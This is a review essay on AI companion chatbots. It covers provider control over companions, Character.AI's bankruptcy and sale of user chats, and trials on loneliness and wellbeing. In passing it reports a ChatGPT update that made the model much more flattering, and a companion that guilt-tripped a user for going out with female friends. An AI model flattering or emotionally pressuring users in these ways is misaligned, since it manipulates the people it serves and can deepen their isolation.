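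This suggestion reflects an unusual definition of harm. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would be without it, or worse off than they would be with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose a user's wellbeing would be 50 with no companion, is 55 with the one he has, and would be 60 with one that never made him feel guilty. His companion helps him by 5 points compared with having none, but harms him by 5 points compared with the better-designed one.

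Comparing a companion with a better design helps in deciding what companies should change, but is less useful for deciding whether a particular person should stop using it, since the better version may not exist. Almost any product could also count as harmful under this comparison, because nearly everything could be better. Knox and colleagues say that failing to benefit someone is not in itself harm, but they don't explain how to tell a harmful companion from a mediocre one.

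### The company's control over the companion

A companion that never pressures its user still belongs to a company. Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that a relationship with a companion involves three parties: the user, the AI and the company. The company can change how the AI behaves, and the user can't hold the company to account within the relationship.

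Companies have several times changed how their chatbots behave. Replika's companions changed overnight when the company removed erotic role-play. Character.AI tightened its filters in 2023 and 2024, and characters that people had talked to for months became evasive. In April 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT much more flattering, then reversed the change within days.

Lange compares the company with parents who employ a nanny. The parents can set her hours and ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire someone else, because they can't change her personality. A companion's provider can change its personality while the user goes on talking to it. If a friend suddenly becomes cold, one can ask him why and expect an answer, but a companion changed by its provider didn't make the decision the user is asking about.

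Users can choose their companion's name and personality, but only within limits that the company sets and can change. They can also complain together, and companies sometimes give way. But they have this power as customers rather than as partners, and it probably does little to help a user whose companion has changed in a way that nobody else minds.

The company also keeps the record of the relationship. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that human relationships benefit from both people forgetting. A husband can't quote what his wife said about her sister four years ago, so she can change her mind and old quarrels can fade. A company can store every message for years, search the messages and combine them, while the user remembers only parts of the conversations.

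Dorri and Zwick think this gives the company power even if it never misuses the record. People may hold back because they know the system keeps what they write, or come to rely on it for an account of their own past. The paper doesn't test these predictions. Users also like the memory. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt her companion cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned long before. Dorri and Zwick expect the drawbacks to be smaller if users can see and delete what the system has stored.

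Interdependence theory can describe the imbalance. The less a partner would lose if the relationship ended, the more freely they can set its terms. A user with poor alternatives, like Owen in the earlier example, would lose a lot by leaving, while a company with millions of users would lose only one subscription.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's recent history shows both kinds of control at once. The company, once valued at over $1 billion, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

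When Character.AI went bankrupt, the assets it put up for sale included users' private conversations. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of these chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would keep running and that user data would transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

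This is a much gentler outcome for adult users than the closure of Soulmate, because they can keep talking to the same characters. But a woman who told a Character.AI boyfriend about her marriage in 2024 did not choose the company that will now hold that conversation. Lange notes that Character.AI's terms gave it permanent rights over what users wrote, even after they deleted their accounts, so deleting hers might not have helped much. The new owner could leave her companion unchanged, or change its personality or price within a week.

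### Does this power harm a user who is content?

Many users will never go through a shutdown or a bad update. Suppose Ruth enjoys her companion, sees plenty of her friends, and never thinks about the company. If harm means being worse off than she would otherwise have been, the company's unused power has not harmed her.

It does expose her to a risk, though. To use invented numbers, suppose the companion adds 5 points to her wellbeing in a year when it keeps running. There is a 10% chance each year that the company shuts it down, in which case she gains nothing and grief costs her 20 points. Her expected gain is

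(0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 20) = 2.5

The risk halves the companion's value, but Ruth still expects to be better off with it. Human relationships carry similar risks, since friends die or move away. A company could reduce the companion's risk, though, and Ruth cannot judge how large that risk is.

Lange argues that the company wrongs Ruth even if it never harms her. The argument rests on a comparison with a financial firm that trains its advisers to win clients' trust through months of personal attention. The firm can't then claim that it owes those clients nothing because it never promised anything. Similarly, a company that designs a companion to seem committed encourages expectations while keeping the power to disappoint them. Lange considers this a reason against such designs, but thinks other considerations, such as the benefits to users, could outweigh it.

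Lange argues that the design works on Ruth even though she knows she is using a product, because months of warm, personal attention lead people to expect commitment regardless of what they know. This is plausible for some users. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants concluded that her companion "probably really did love me". It is less plausible for the many people who regard their chatbot as a tool, so the argument is stronger against an app that sells a romantic partner than against a general assistant that someone happens to confide in.

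Harming people is different from wronging them, and the two require different evidence. Ruth's wellbeing can show whether she is better off. Judging whether the company treats her fairly requires looking at what it led her to expect, how much warning it gives before changes, and whether she can take her companion's memories elsewhere. Knox and colleagues suggest further protections, such as insurance that would pay to keep a companion running or a duty to release its code.

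Such measures would also help Ruth in the ordinary sense. If ample notice and a copy of her conversations halved the harm of a shutdown to 10 points, her expected gain would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. Lange would still object, because the company could keep rewriting the companion's personality, and Ruth's complaints to the companion would still not reach the people who changed it.

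## Whether companion use causes changes in loneliness and wellbeing

The example assumed that Ruth's companion added 5 points to her wellbeing. Nobody can measure that effect for a real person, because it depends on how her life would have gone without the companion. But researchers can estimate an average effect across many people. They have tried several methods, and at first the results seem to contradict each other.

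### Lonely people look for company

People who talk to AI about personal matters tend to be lonelier than people who don't. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes a German survey of nearly 3,300 adults that found this pattern, especially among men and young people. In a survey by the French research institute CRÉDOC, 40% of people who used AI for emotional or relational conversation always or often felt alone, compared with 18% of everyone else.

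These gaps could exist because AI makes people lonely, or because lonely people have more reason to talk to an AI (reverse causation). CRÉDOC also asked about five complaints, including insomnia, back pain and depression. Among people with four or five of them, 17% used AI in this way, compared with 6% of those with none. Using a chatbot is unlikely to cause back pain, so at least some of these people were probably struggling before they started.

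Reverse causation could produce the whole gap in loneliness. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 are often lonely, and AI has no effect on loneliness. If 17% of the lonely people and 6% of the others use AI, there are 34 lonely users and 48 other users, so 41% of users are lonely. Of the 918 people who don't use it, 166 are lonely, or 18%. These percentages are almost exactly the French figures.

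A companion can also look helpful because people often join a companion programme when they are unusually lonely, and many of them would feel somewhat better a few months later anyway. This could explain some of the decline in loneliness reported by a pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults in New York talked to an AI chatbot (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*).

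### Comparing people with their earlier selves

Researchers can remove part of the problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. Suppose Jonas usually scores 60 on a loneliness scale and chats with a companion for two hours a week, while Bea usually scores 30 and has never tried one. In a one-time survey, these two people would add to the evidence that companion use and loneliness go together. Another approach is to ignore the gap between them and check whether Jonas is lonelier than usual in the months after he has chatted more than usual. In simplified form:

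loneliness now = a × loneliness last time + b × companion use last time

Each quantity is the distance from Jonas's own average. The number a is how much of a lonely spell carries over to the next survey, and b is the link between use and later loneliness. Being shy or living in a remote village throughout the study affects Jonas's average, but it can't create a link between his ups and downs in use and those in loneliness. The method needs at least three survey rounds, and *Living with AI Companions* had only two.

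The method can't rule out other causes that change over time. Jonas's girlfriend might start to lose interest in December. He turns to a chatbot in January, she leaves in March, and by April he is lonelier than usual. His chatbot use came before the loneliness but didn't cause it.

The most useful study of this kind is Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), published in Psychological Science. They surveyed adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people took part, 979 of them answered all four surveys, and between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially.

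When people's social use of chatbots increased, they tended to report more emotional isolation about four months later. The researchers measured isolation with a single question. People who scored lower on a broader and more stable measure of social connection later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant fall in connection.

Elizabeth Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a sense of connection to others is closer to a stable self-image than feelings of isolation are. A chatbot might therefore affect feelings of isolation without changing how people see themselves. But answers to a single question also contain more random error than those to a longer scale, and researchers who test several measures are more likely to find a link on at least one by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory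 and urge caution.

They also accounted for life events, which helps with a breakup like Jonas's if he reports it, but helps less with a friendship that fades over six months without any event to report. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is easy to believe, but experiments are needed to support the further finding that chatbots then make them lonelier.

### Small trials

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report the four-week ChatGPT trial of 981 people that Shi and colleagues used in their argument about path dependence. The researchers assigned people conversation topics and had them use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Personal conversations changed which kind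 of listener people said they preferred, but there is no clear sign that they made people lonelier within a month.

Fang and colleagues also found that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This second result is only a correlation, since a bad month might have led a participant both to chat longer and to end up lonelier. Because everyone in the trial got a chatbot, the trial can't show whether having one is better or worse than not having one.

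Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and did the activity on an average of 6.6 days a week. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering belonging and satisfaction with social life) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

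The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 in the word-game group). Perhaps chatting reminded people of what they were missing, which could be good for them if it led them to phone a friend. But by day 21 the groups no longer differed significantly. The researchers made about 18 such comparisons, so we would expect roughly one to look significant by chance.

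People who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had affected their human relationships more, mostly for the better, but their social health scores showed no such pattern. People who attributed humanlike qualities to the word games also reported more effects on their relationships, so some participants may have given high ratings to everything.

A trial with 155 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, which would be 9 points on the 100-point WHO-5 if its standard deviation is 20. It can easily miss a smaller effect. The results are therefore good evidence that ten minutes a day with Replika doesn't greatly change the average person's social life in three weeks, but they are compatible with a modest benefit or harm.

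The student trial that found texting a random peer more effective against loneliness than texting a supportive chatbot has since appeared in a journal as *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026). Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that both groups sent about eight to ten messages a day, which suggests that the difference didn't arise simply because students wrote more to a person.

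UBC reports that students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to the chatbot, and Li suggests that giving support may help people feel they matter. This fits Smith and colleagues' complaint that chatbots require too little of their users. Li's suggestion is still a guess, because the researchers did not assign how much support students gave.

Students who used the chatbot did no better than the third group, who wrote one sentence a day in a journal, but there was no sign that the chatbot made them lonelier. With roughly 100 students in each group, however, this trial could also have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

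### A very large trial in France

A much larger trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports that the study had 12,365 participants.

The people instructed to talk to an AI rated the conversations as pleasant. But compared with the control group, they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, felt more depressed, ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. A researcher who asked only whether they enjoyed the conversations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the conversations affected them.

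These effects could be very small. In the trial's public registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers calculated that 8,000 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, or about one point on the WHO-5. A trial this large can detect an effect that hardly anyone would notice in their own life.

The trial also can't show how much of the harm came from talking to an AI rather than from thinking about one's problems every day, because the control group had no new activity. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", but a diary could do that too. A third group that wrote about personal matters each day would have helped separate the two effects.

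Participants also knew what the researchers had asked them to do. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a month because they were asked to may start to wonder why they have nobody else to tell, and rate themselves as lonelier. This explanation is less convincing for the extra dinners alone, because dinners are easier to count than feelings are to rate.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) restricted people's AI use, whereas the French researchers had increased it. Zhao and Wang's team randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

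The control group also gave up AI, but only for a day, partly to make participants less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
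| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions per day, from daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew over the two weeks |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

People who went two weeks without AI became slightly less lonely and saw more of other people, but the break had no clear effect on their emotions or general wellbeing.

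This is surprising because most participants didn't use AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants described asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues instead of using AI. About 8% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned turning to people like this, and 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from devices. Overall, 42% described better social interactions, another 42% reported little or no change, and 9% said things had got worse or were mixed.

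The drop in loneliness is small and fairly uncertain. Based on the reported p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. More people left the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could distort the comparison if, for example, mainly less lonely people left the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropouts.

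The payments might also have affected the results. People who gave up AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for those who gave it up for one day, and may have felt pleased with themselves for managing it. The study also accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who valued it most.

Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was still there, at −0.16. The two-week group also reported using AI less than the one-day group. But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. Either the records came from too few people to show the difference, or the two-week group overstated how much they had cut down. In the second case, they may also have overstated how much less lonely they felt.

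### Losing company without gaining a companion

If Zhao and colleagues are right, AI can reduce someone's contact with other people even if that person has no relationship with it. Suppose Elif used to ring her mother to ask how long to cook lentils, and the call usually turned into half an hour of family news. Now she asks ChatGPT and gets the answer in five seconds. She feels no attachment to ChatGPT, has never confided in it, and would happily switch to a rival. She would score very low on most measures of her relationship with ChatGPT, even though using it means she talks to her mother less.

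This is a serious problem for using relationship science to detect harm. Commitment, attachment and perceived responsiveness all concern how a person feels about a partner, and Elif doesn't regard ChatGPT as one. Most surveys of companion users would leave her out.

Results for companion users are harder to interpret when they also use general-purpose assistants. A man with a Replika girlfriend may ask ChatGPT for the advice he once got from his brother. A researcher who finds that he sees less of his brother will probably attribute the change to Replika. If the researcher compares him with people who use AI only for work, the comparison will not show any loss of contact that both groups share.

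But the trial doesn't prove that practical use was responsible, because about 80% of participants had used AI for social purposes at some point, even if rarely. Losing the occasional late-night chat about a breakup might have mattered more than losing help with spreadsheets. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had had their ChatGPT accounts longer, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines, but it was no larger among people who spent more time with AI each day.

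The effect may not be specific to AI either. In earlier experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, people who gave up social media also did more with others offline. Researchers could test this by having a third group give up another screen activity, such as watching videos.

In the meantime, a researcher can account for losses like Elif's by asking people who they go to for help and how often they talk to each one. Both questions apply whether or not the person thinks of the AI as a companion.

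### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different things.

| Trial | People | Length | Assigned activity | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | One type of chatbot conversation | Other types | No significant difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika | Word games | No significant difference |
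| Li and colleagues | 296 | 2 weeks | Supportive chatbot | Texting a peer, or a daily sentence | Fell only with a peer |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Daily personal talk with an AI | Carrying on as usual | Rose |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | No AI assistants | One day without them | Fell slightly |

If any regular AI use slightly reduces the time users spend with other people, trials that compare one chatbot with another won't detect the reduction, because both groups lose about the same amount of time. That could explain why neither Fang and colleagues nor Kirk and colleagues found an effect on loneliness.

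If Replika increased loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, a trial with 155 people would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting it, so Guingrich and Graziano's results don't contradict the French ones. Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have made the conversations less personal.

People can feel better after each conversation with an AI companion and still feel no better after a month, so a study's result can depend on when it measures the effect. De Freitas and colleagues measured relief within minutes, while Folk and Dunn looked for changes over months. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that feeling good in the moment is "the easy thing to test".

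People who have just started using AI may also respond differently from those who have used it for years. The Americans who gave up ChatGPT had used it long enough to lose the habit of asking friends for help, so they could regain that habit when they stopped. Someone who has used a chatbot for two weeks probably still has it. But the effect of stopping may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. People who give up AI for a fortnight may make a special effort to see friends, and that effort could fade.

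The trials also assigned people to use AI or to stop using it, whereas companion users ordinarily choose when to turn to a chatbot. They may choose the moments when it helps most, such as a bad night when nobody else is awake. People told to talk to a chatbot every day would also do so on many evenings when they had nothing to say and would have done better to go out. The trials might therefore make companions look worse than they are for people who want them, or better if those people are more likely to overuse them.

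Some uses of AI may increase human contact. In another experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Those who used an AI to prepare were more likely to go on to have the conversation than those who talked to the AI about something unrelated.

The French trial and the two-week break from ChatGPT are the most informative about average effects. The first added AI to people's lives and the second removed it, and in both, people were lonelier with more AI. Regular AI use probably makes the average adult slightly lonelier. That may not hold for people who chose an AI companion because they had nobody else, since neither trial focused on them.

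### What no trial has tested

No trial has yet randomly assigned people attached to an AI companion to either keep it or give it up, or people who want one to either get it now or wait. The trials so far have lasted about a month at most, which is too short to show whether users' friends stop contacting them.

There is little evidence on very lonely people, whom Dunn considers an urgent case. PsyPost describes a randomised study of 120 severely lonely students in which Replika appeared to help. That is encouraging, but one small study of students can't show how a year of use would affect someone such as a housebound widower.

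Taking a companion away from someone who loves it could cause the kind of grief that followed Replika's changes in 2023. A waiting-list trial would be kinder. Researchers could recruit people who were about to sign up for a companion app, let a random half start at once, and pay the rest to wait six months. Those who waited would spend their time as they otherwise would have, so the difference between the groups would estimate W(companion) − W(alternative) for people who want a companion.

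Some of the people waiting would probably download a different app, so the researchers would have to check for that. They would also need about 3,100 people to complete the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations.

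## Which users gain and which lose

Even a trial of 3,100 people would estimate only an average effect. Suppose a companion raises half its users' wellbeing by 5 points out of 100 and lowers the other half's by 5. The average effect would be zero, so the trial would probably detect no effect.

If half of users gained 5 points of wellbeing and half lost 5, the average would stay the same, but scores would spread out slightly. If the standard deviation was 20 points and the gains and losses didn't depend on where people started, it would rise to √(20² + 5²), or about 20.6. Researchers would need roughly 17,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. They would need only about 500 if they correctly guessed in advance which half would gain, such as people who live alone, and compared the effect in the two halves.

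So it helps a lot to have a good guess about who gains, and several research groups have looked for one.

### Who is lonely, and whom the chatbot makes lonely

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 people who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. The most common reason for starting was curiosity about the technology, and only about 12% had started for companionship. The paper's statistical model explained about half of the variation in loneliness. The table shows the standardised coefficients of the model's main predictors.

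| Predictor | Coefficient for loneliness |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism, a tendency to worry and get upset | 0.36 |
| Larger social network | −0.32 |
| Problematic chatbot use, such as losing control over it | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | −0.15 |
| Liking the chatbot as a social partner | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Longer chatbot sessions | 0.06 (not significant) |

The amount of use was barely related to loneliness. Session length had a correlation of only 0.10 with loneliness before the researchers controlled for other factors, and frequency of use had no significant correlation. People with longer sessions reported more problematic use, which was associated with loneliness, but this indirect link was less than 0.02 standard deviations.

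The model is good at identifying lonely users, but that isn't the same as identifying users whom the chatbot makes lonely. A nervous person with few friends would probably be lonely without one. A simplified version of such a model shows the difference:

loneliness = a + b × use + c × trait + d × (use × trait)

Here c is how much lonelier people with the trait are, and d is how much the trait changes the link between use and loneliness. The 0.36 for neuroticism is a value of c, but we need d to find out who gains and who loses.

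Liu and colleagues' final model contains only one d, which is 0.05 and is for how much users liked someone close to them. The coefficient for session length was therefore about 0.11 (0.06 + 0.05) for a user one standard deviation above average on this measure, and about 0.01 for a user one standard deviation below. The researchers suggest that time with a chatbot may feel more like a loss to people who have someone they would rather be with. But the result only just reached significance (p = 0.049) in an exploratory analysis, so it could easily be due to chance.

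### Heavy users who are not lonely

Liu and colleagues also sorted their participants into seven types. They used k-means clustering, which divides people into a chosen number of groups so that each person's scores are close to their group's average. The last three columns show how far each type was from the average participant, in standard deviations.

| Type | Share of users | Session length | Loneliness | Problematic use |
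|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | +0.19 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | +0.68 | −0.24 | +0.75 |
| Lonely light | 15% | +0.05 | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | −0.27 | +0.68 | +0.59 |
| AI-wary light | 12% | −0.31 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | −0.52 | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Disengaged light | 8% | −0.60 | −0.01 | −0.56 |

Liu and colleagues were most struck by the contrast between the fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate ones. Both groups reported a lot of problematic use, but the lonely moderate users were much lonelier. The fulfilled users' sessions were longer by almost a full standard deviation, although Liu and colleagues describe the two groups' usage patterns as similar. This is good evidence against treating long sessions by themselves as a warning sign.

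The study doesn't show that the fulfilled users gained anything. They had adequate social ties and said the chatbot had improved their dealings with other people, but they might have been even less lonely without it. The researchers also used loneliness to form the groups, so it is unsurprising that the groups differ in loneliness.

### Users who make the AI part of themselves

A newer study, *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026), sorted users by how they experience the relationship, without using loneliness as a criterion. It starts from the theory that people have a basic drive to extend their abilities, knowledge and perspectives, and that they can do this by making a partner part of their sense of self, which psychologists call self-expansion. For example, a man who marries a keen sailor may come to think of sailing, and her sailing friends, as partly his own.

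Sahandi and Banks reanalysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who talked to AI socially, three quarters of them with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. They used five measures:

- how enriching the exchanges felt
- how bonded and in tune with the AI people felt
- how far usefulness motivated them
- how far they thought the AI could feel
- how much the AI overlapped with their sense of self, which they showed by choosing among seven pairs of overlapping circles

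The researchers then used latent profile analysis, which assumes that a sample contains several hidden groups with different typical scores and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group. They settled on five profiles. All scores below are out of 7.

| Profile | Share of users | Overlap with self | Usefulness as a motive | AI can feel | Connected and cared for | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
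| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 4.56 | 1.13 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 5.40 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 5.21 | 3.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 6.23 | 3.36 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 6.95 | 3.94 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

People who felt closest to the AI also cared most about its usefulness, so a user can see it as both a tool and a companion. Even the users who felt closest to it were undecided about whether it could feel anything.

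The profiles explained 34% of the variation in feeling connected and cared for, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI can meet some immediate needs for connection without resolving a person's wider isolation. That may be right, but the 34% is less impressive than it looks because the measures overlap to some extent. The researchers used a measure of bonding with the AI to form the profiles, and the connection questions asked how talking to the AI affected people's sense of closeness and care. The 4% is more informative because the loneliness questions were about the user's life.

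The most bonded users were the least lonely, contrary to what critics of companions would expect. But there were only about 30 of them, and they differed clearly in loneliness from just two of the other four profiles. They may also have counted the AI as company when they answered, and a one-time survey can't show whether bonding with it made them less lonely or being less lonely made them more likely to bond with it.

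### Does AI amplify what users bring to it?

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why the same technology could help one person and harm another. The researchers interviewed 30 people in ongoing intimate relationships with AI, most of them young women they had found through the Chinese social platform Rednote. Ten also had a human partner. The researchers concluded that a companion pushes users further in whatever emotional direction they are already heading. The user shapes the AI's personality, the AI responds to match, and each exchange strengthens the pattern.

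One woman who had left a violent partner first modelled her AI on him, then gradually turned it into someone who guided her. She said she had become more confident and calmer with complaints at work. Another participant said she had become selfish and calculating, and had less patience with her dog because a simulated pet was easier. Her therapist had first suggested chatting with AI but later advised her to rely on it less.

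Pang and colleagues think that whether a person benefits or is harmed depends on the state they are in when they start, whether they notice when to step back, and whether they belong to a community of other users. As an example of community support, one experienced user made a point of contacting others who seemed to have isolated themselves with their AI.

Interviews are good for finding out that such experiences exist and how people make sense of them. A loneliness questionnaire would never have recorded the detail about the dog. Trust also matters. The researchers got candid answers partly because they belonged to the same culture of virtual romance as the people they interviewed, and two had tried AI intimacy themselves. They acknowledge that this could also have made them too sympathetic.

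But 30 interviews can't show how common either outcome is. Only people in a relationship with an AI could take part, so the study left out anyone who had quit in distress or because they no longer needed it.

Interviews also can't establish that the AI amplified anything, because the researchers learned about each person's starting state and outcome at the same time. The woman who had left a violent partner had been heartbroken and had thought about suicide. If AI intensifies a person's emotional state, she should have got worse. Pang and colleagues can reply that she came wanting to heal and that the AI amplified that desire. But if we infer what someone wanted from how things turned out, no outcome could disprove the theory.

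A fair test would measure whether people's wellbeing is rising or falling before they start using a companion. Suppose Mei's has been rising by 1 point a month and Jun's has been falling by 1. If a companion amplifies existing trends, Mei's might then rise by 2 points a month and Jun's fall by 2. If both then rise by 1 point a month, the companion has helped Jun without amplifying either trend. Researchers would also need to compare users with similar people who don't have a companion, since moods change direction anyway.

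The amplifier account probably understates the product's own effect. Pang and colleagues call the technology agnostic, in that it magnifies whatever users bring to it. But one man's companion went quiet when he mentioned going out with female friends, and said it hoped he wouldn't forget about it, which made him feel guilty. It is hard to attribute the companion's behavior to him. When Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots that differed in warmth, the warmth affected how attached they became, even though the groups were alike on average at the start.

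### Could companions widen social inequality?

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in September 2026, makes the more specific prediction that well-connected users will gain practice for their relationships, while isolated users will get a replacement for relationships. The data support some parts of this prediction better than others.

The claim about practice is plausible, because rehearsing a conversation is only useful to someone who has a person to talk to. In the experiment by Dunn and her colleagues, preparing with an AI made people more likely to have a difficult conversation. But every participant already had such a conversation to prepare for, so the experiment can't show what happens to people who don't.

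There is less support for the idea that companions are worse for isolated users. Isolated users are worse off on average, but they probably would be without companions too. Where researchers have checked whether the link between use and wellbeing depends on social ties, the results, if anything, suggest the opposite. Among Character.AI users, intense use was linked to higher wellbeing mainly for people with few confidants. In Liu and colleagues' survey, longer sessions were linked to loneliness mainly for people who were fond of someone close to them. Both results are weak evidence about cause, but neither is what we would expect from the inequality argument.

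Isolated people may also have more to gain, since a chatbot is less likely to replace a friend. The inequality argument is stronger over several years, when the chatbot's comfort might stop someone from looking for friends. No study has followed isolated users long enough to settle this.

AI companions can also widen inequality without harming anyone. Suppose a companion raises the wellbeing score of Grace, who is well connected, from 70 to 74, and that of Viktor, who is isolated, from 40 to 41. The gap grows from 30 points to 33, but both are better off. Taking the companion away would narrow the gap but leave Viktor worse off.

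### How real are the types?

User types are easy to remember, and a company could use them to decide whom to protect. But k-means clustering always produces as many groups as researchers specify, even when no natural groups exist. If used to divide adults into three groups by height, it would produce short, medium and tall groups, although height varies continuously.

One check is the silhouette score, which compares a person's average distance from others in their own group (a) with their average distance from the nearest other group (b):

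silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Liu and colleagues' average score was −0.04, so a typical participant was about as similar to people in a neighbouring group as to people in their own. The researchers call the types exploratory and acknowledge that choosing seven involved judgment.

Sahandi and Banks's profiles are more distinct, but their number is also partly a choice. Six profiles fit best on a standard measure, but the researchers kept five because the sixth only split existing groups. They also describe the profiles as points on a continuum. If so, a single score for how far someone has made the AI part of themselves might be nearly as useful as five labels.

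The choice of measures matters even more. Sahandi and Banks list eight earlier ways of sorting users of chatbots, voice assistants, robots and other devices, each with two to seven groups. Some sort people by personality, others by the role they give the machine or by who seems to be in control. The same woman could be "conscientious curious trusting" in one scheme and a "detached user" in another, and we couldn't tell from either label whether a companion is good for her.

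A user type would be more convincing if it appeared again in a new group of people. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Sahandi and Banks tested this. The survey that Sahandi and Banks reanalysed had a second sample of 249 users, but they left it out because the first sample was larger.

We also don't know whether users stay in one type. Most research on companions looks at users at a single point in time, according to RC Trust's *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (2026). Liu and colleagues wonder whether their lonely light users might become socially challenged frequent users as they lose trust in people. If so, the two types would be stages of the same problem.

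Both studies, using different people and different measures, found some users who were strongly attached to a chatbot and no lonelier than average. This finding is better supported than any particular way of grouping users. It means that strong attachment doesn't reliably identify users who are doing badly.

### Personality or the relationship?

Joel and colleagues found that in relationships between people, personality and other individual traits add almost nothing to predictions of satisfaction once researchers know how someone sees the relationship. If the same were true of AI companions, researchers could stop looking for types of user and just ask people how they see their relationship with their companion.

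It may well be true of satisfaction with the companion, the closest equivalent of what Joel and colleagues predicted, but it doesn't seem to be true of loneliness. In Liu and colleagues' model, the coefficients for neuroticism and social network size were each about four times as large as the one for liking the chatbot. In Sahandi and Banks's data, people's view of the relationship was strongly related to how connected the AI made them feel, but only very weakly to how lonely they were.

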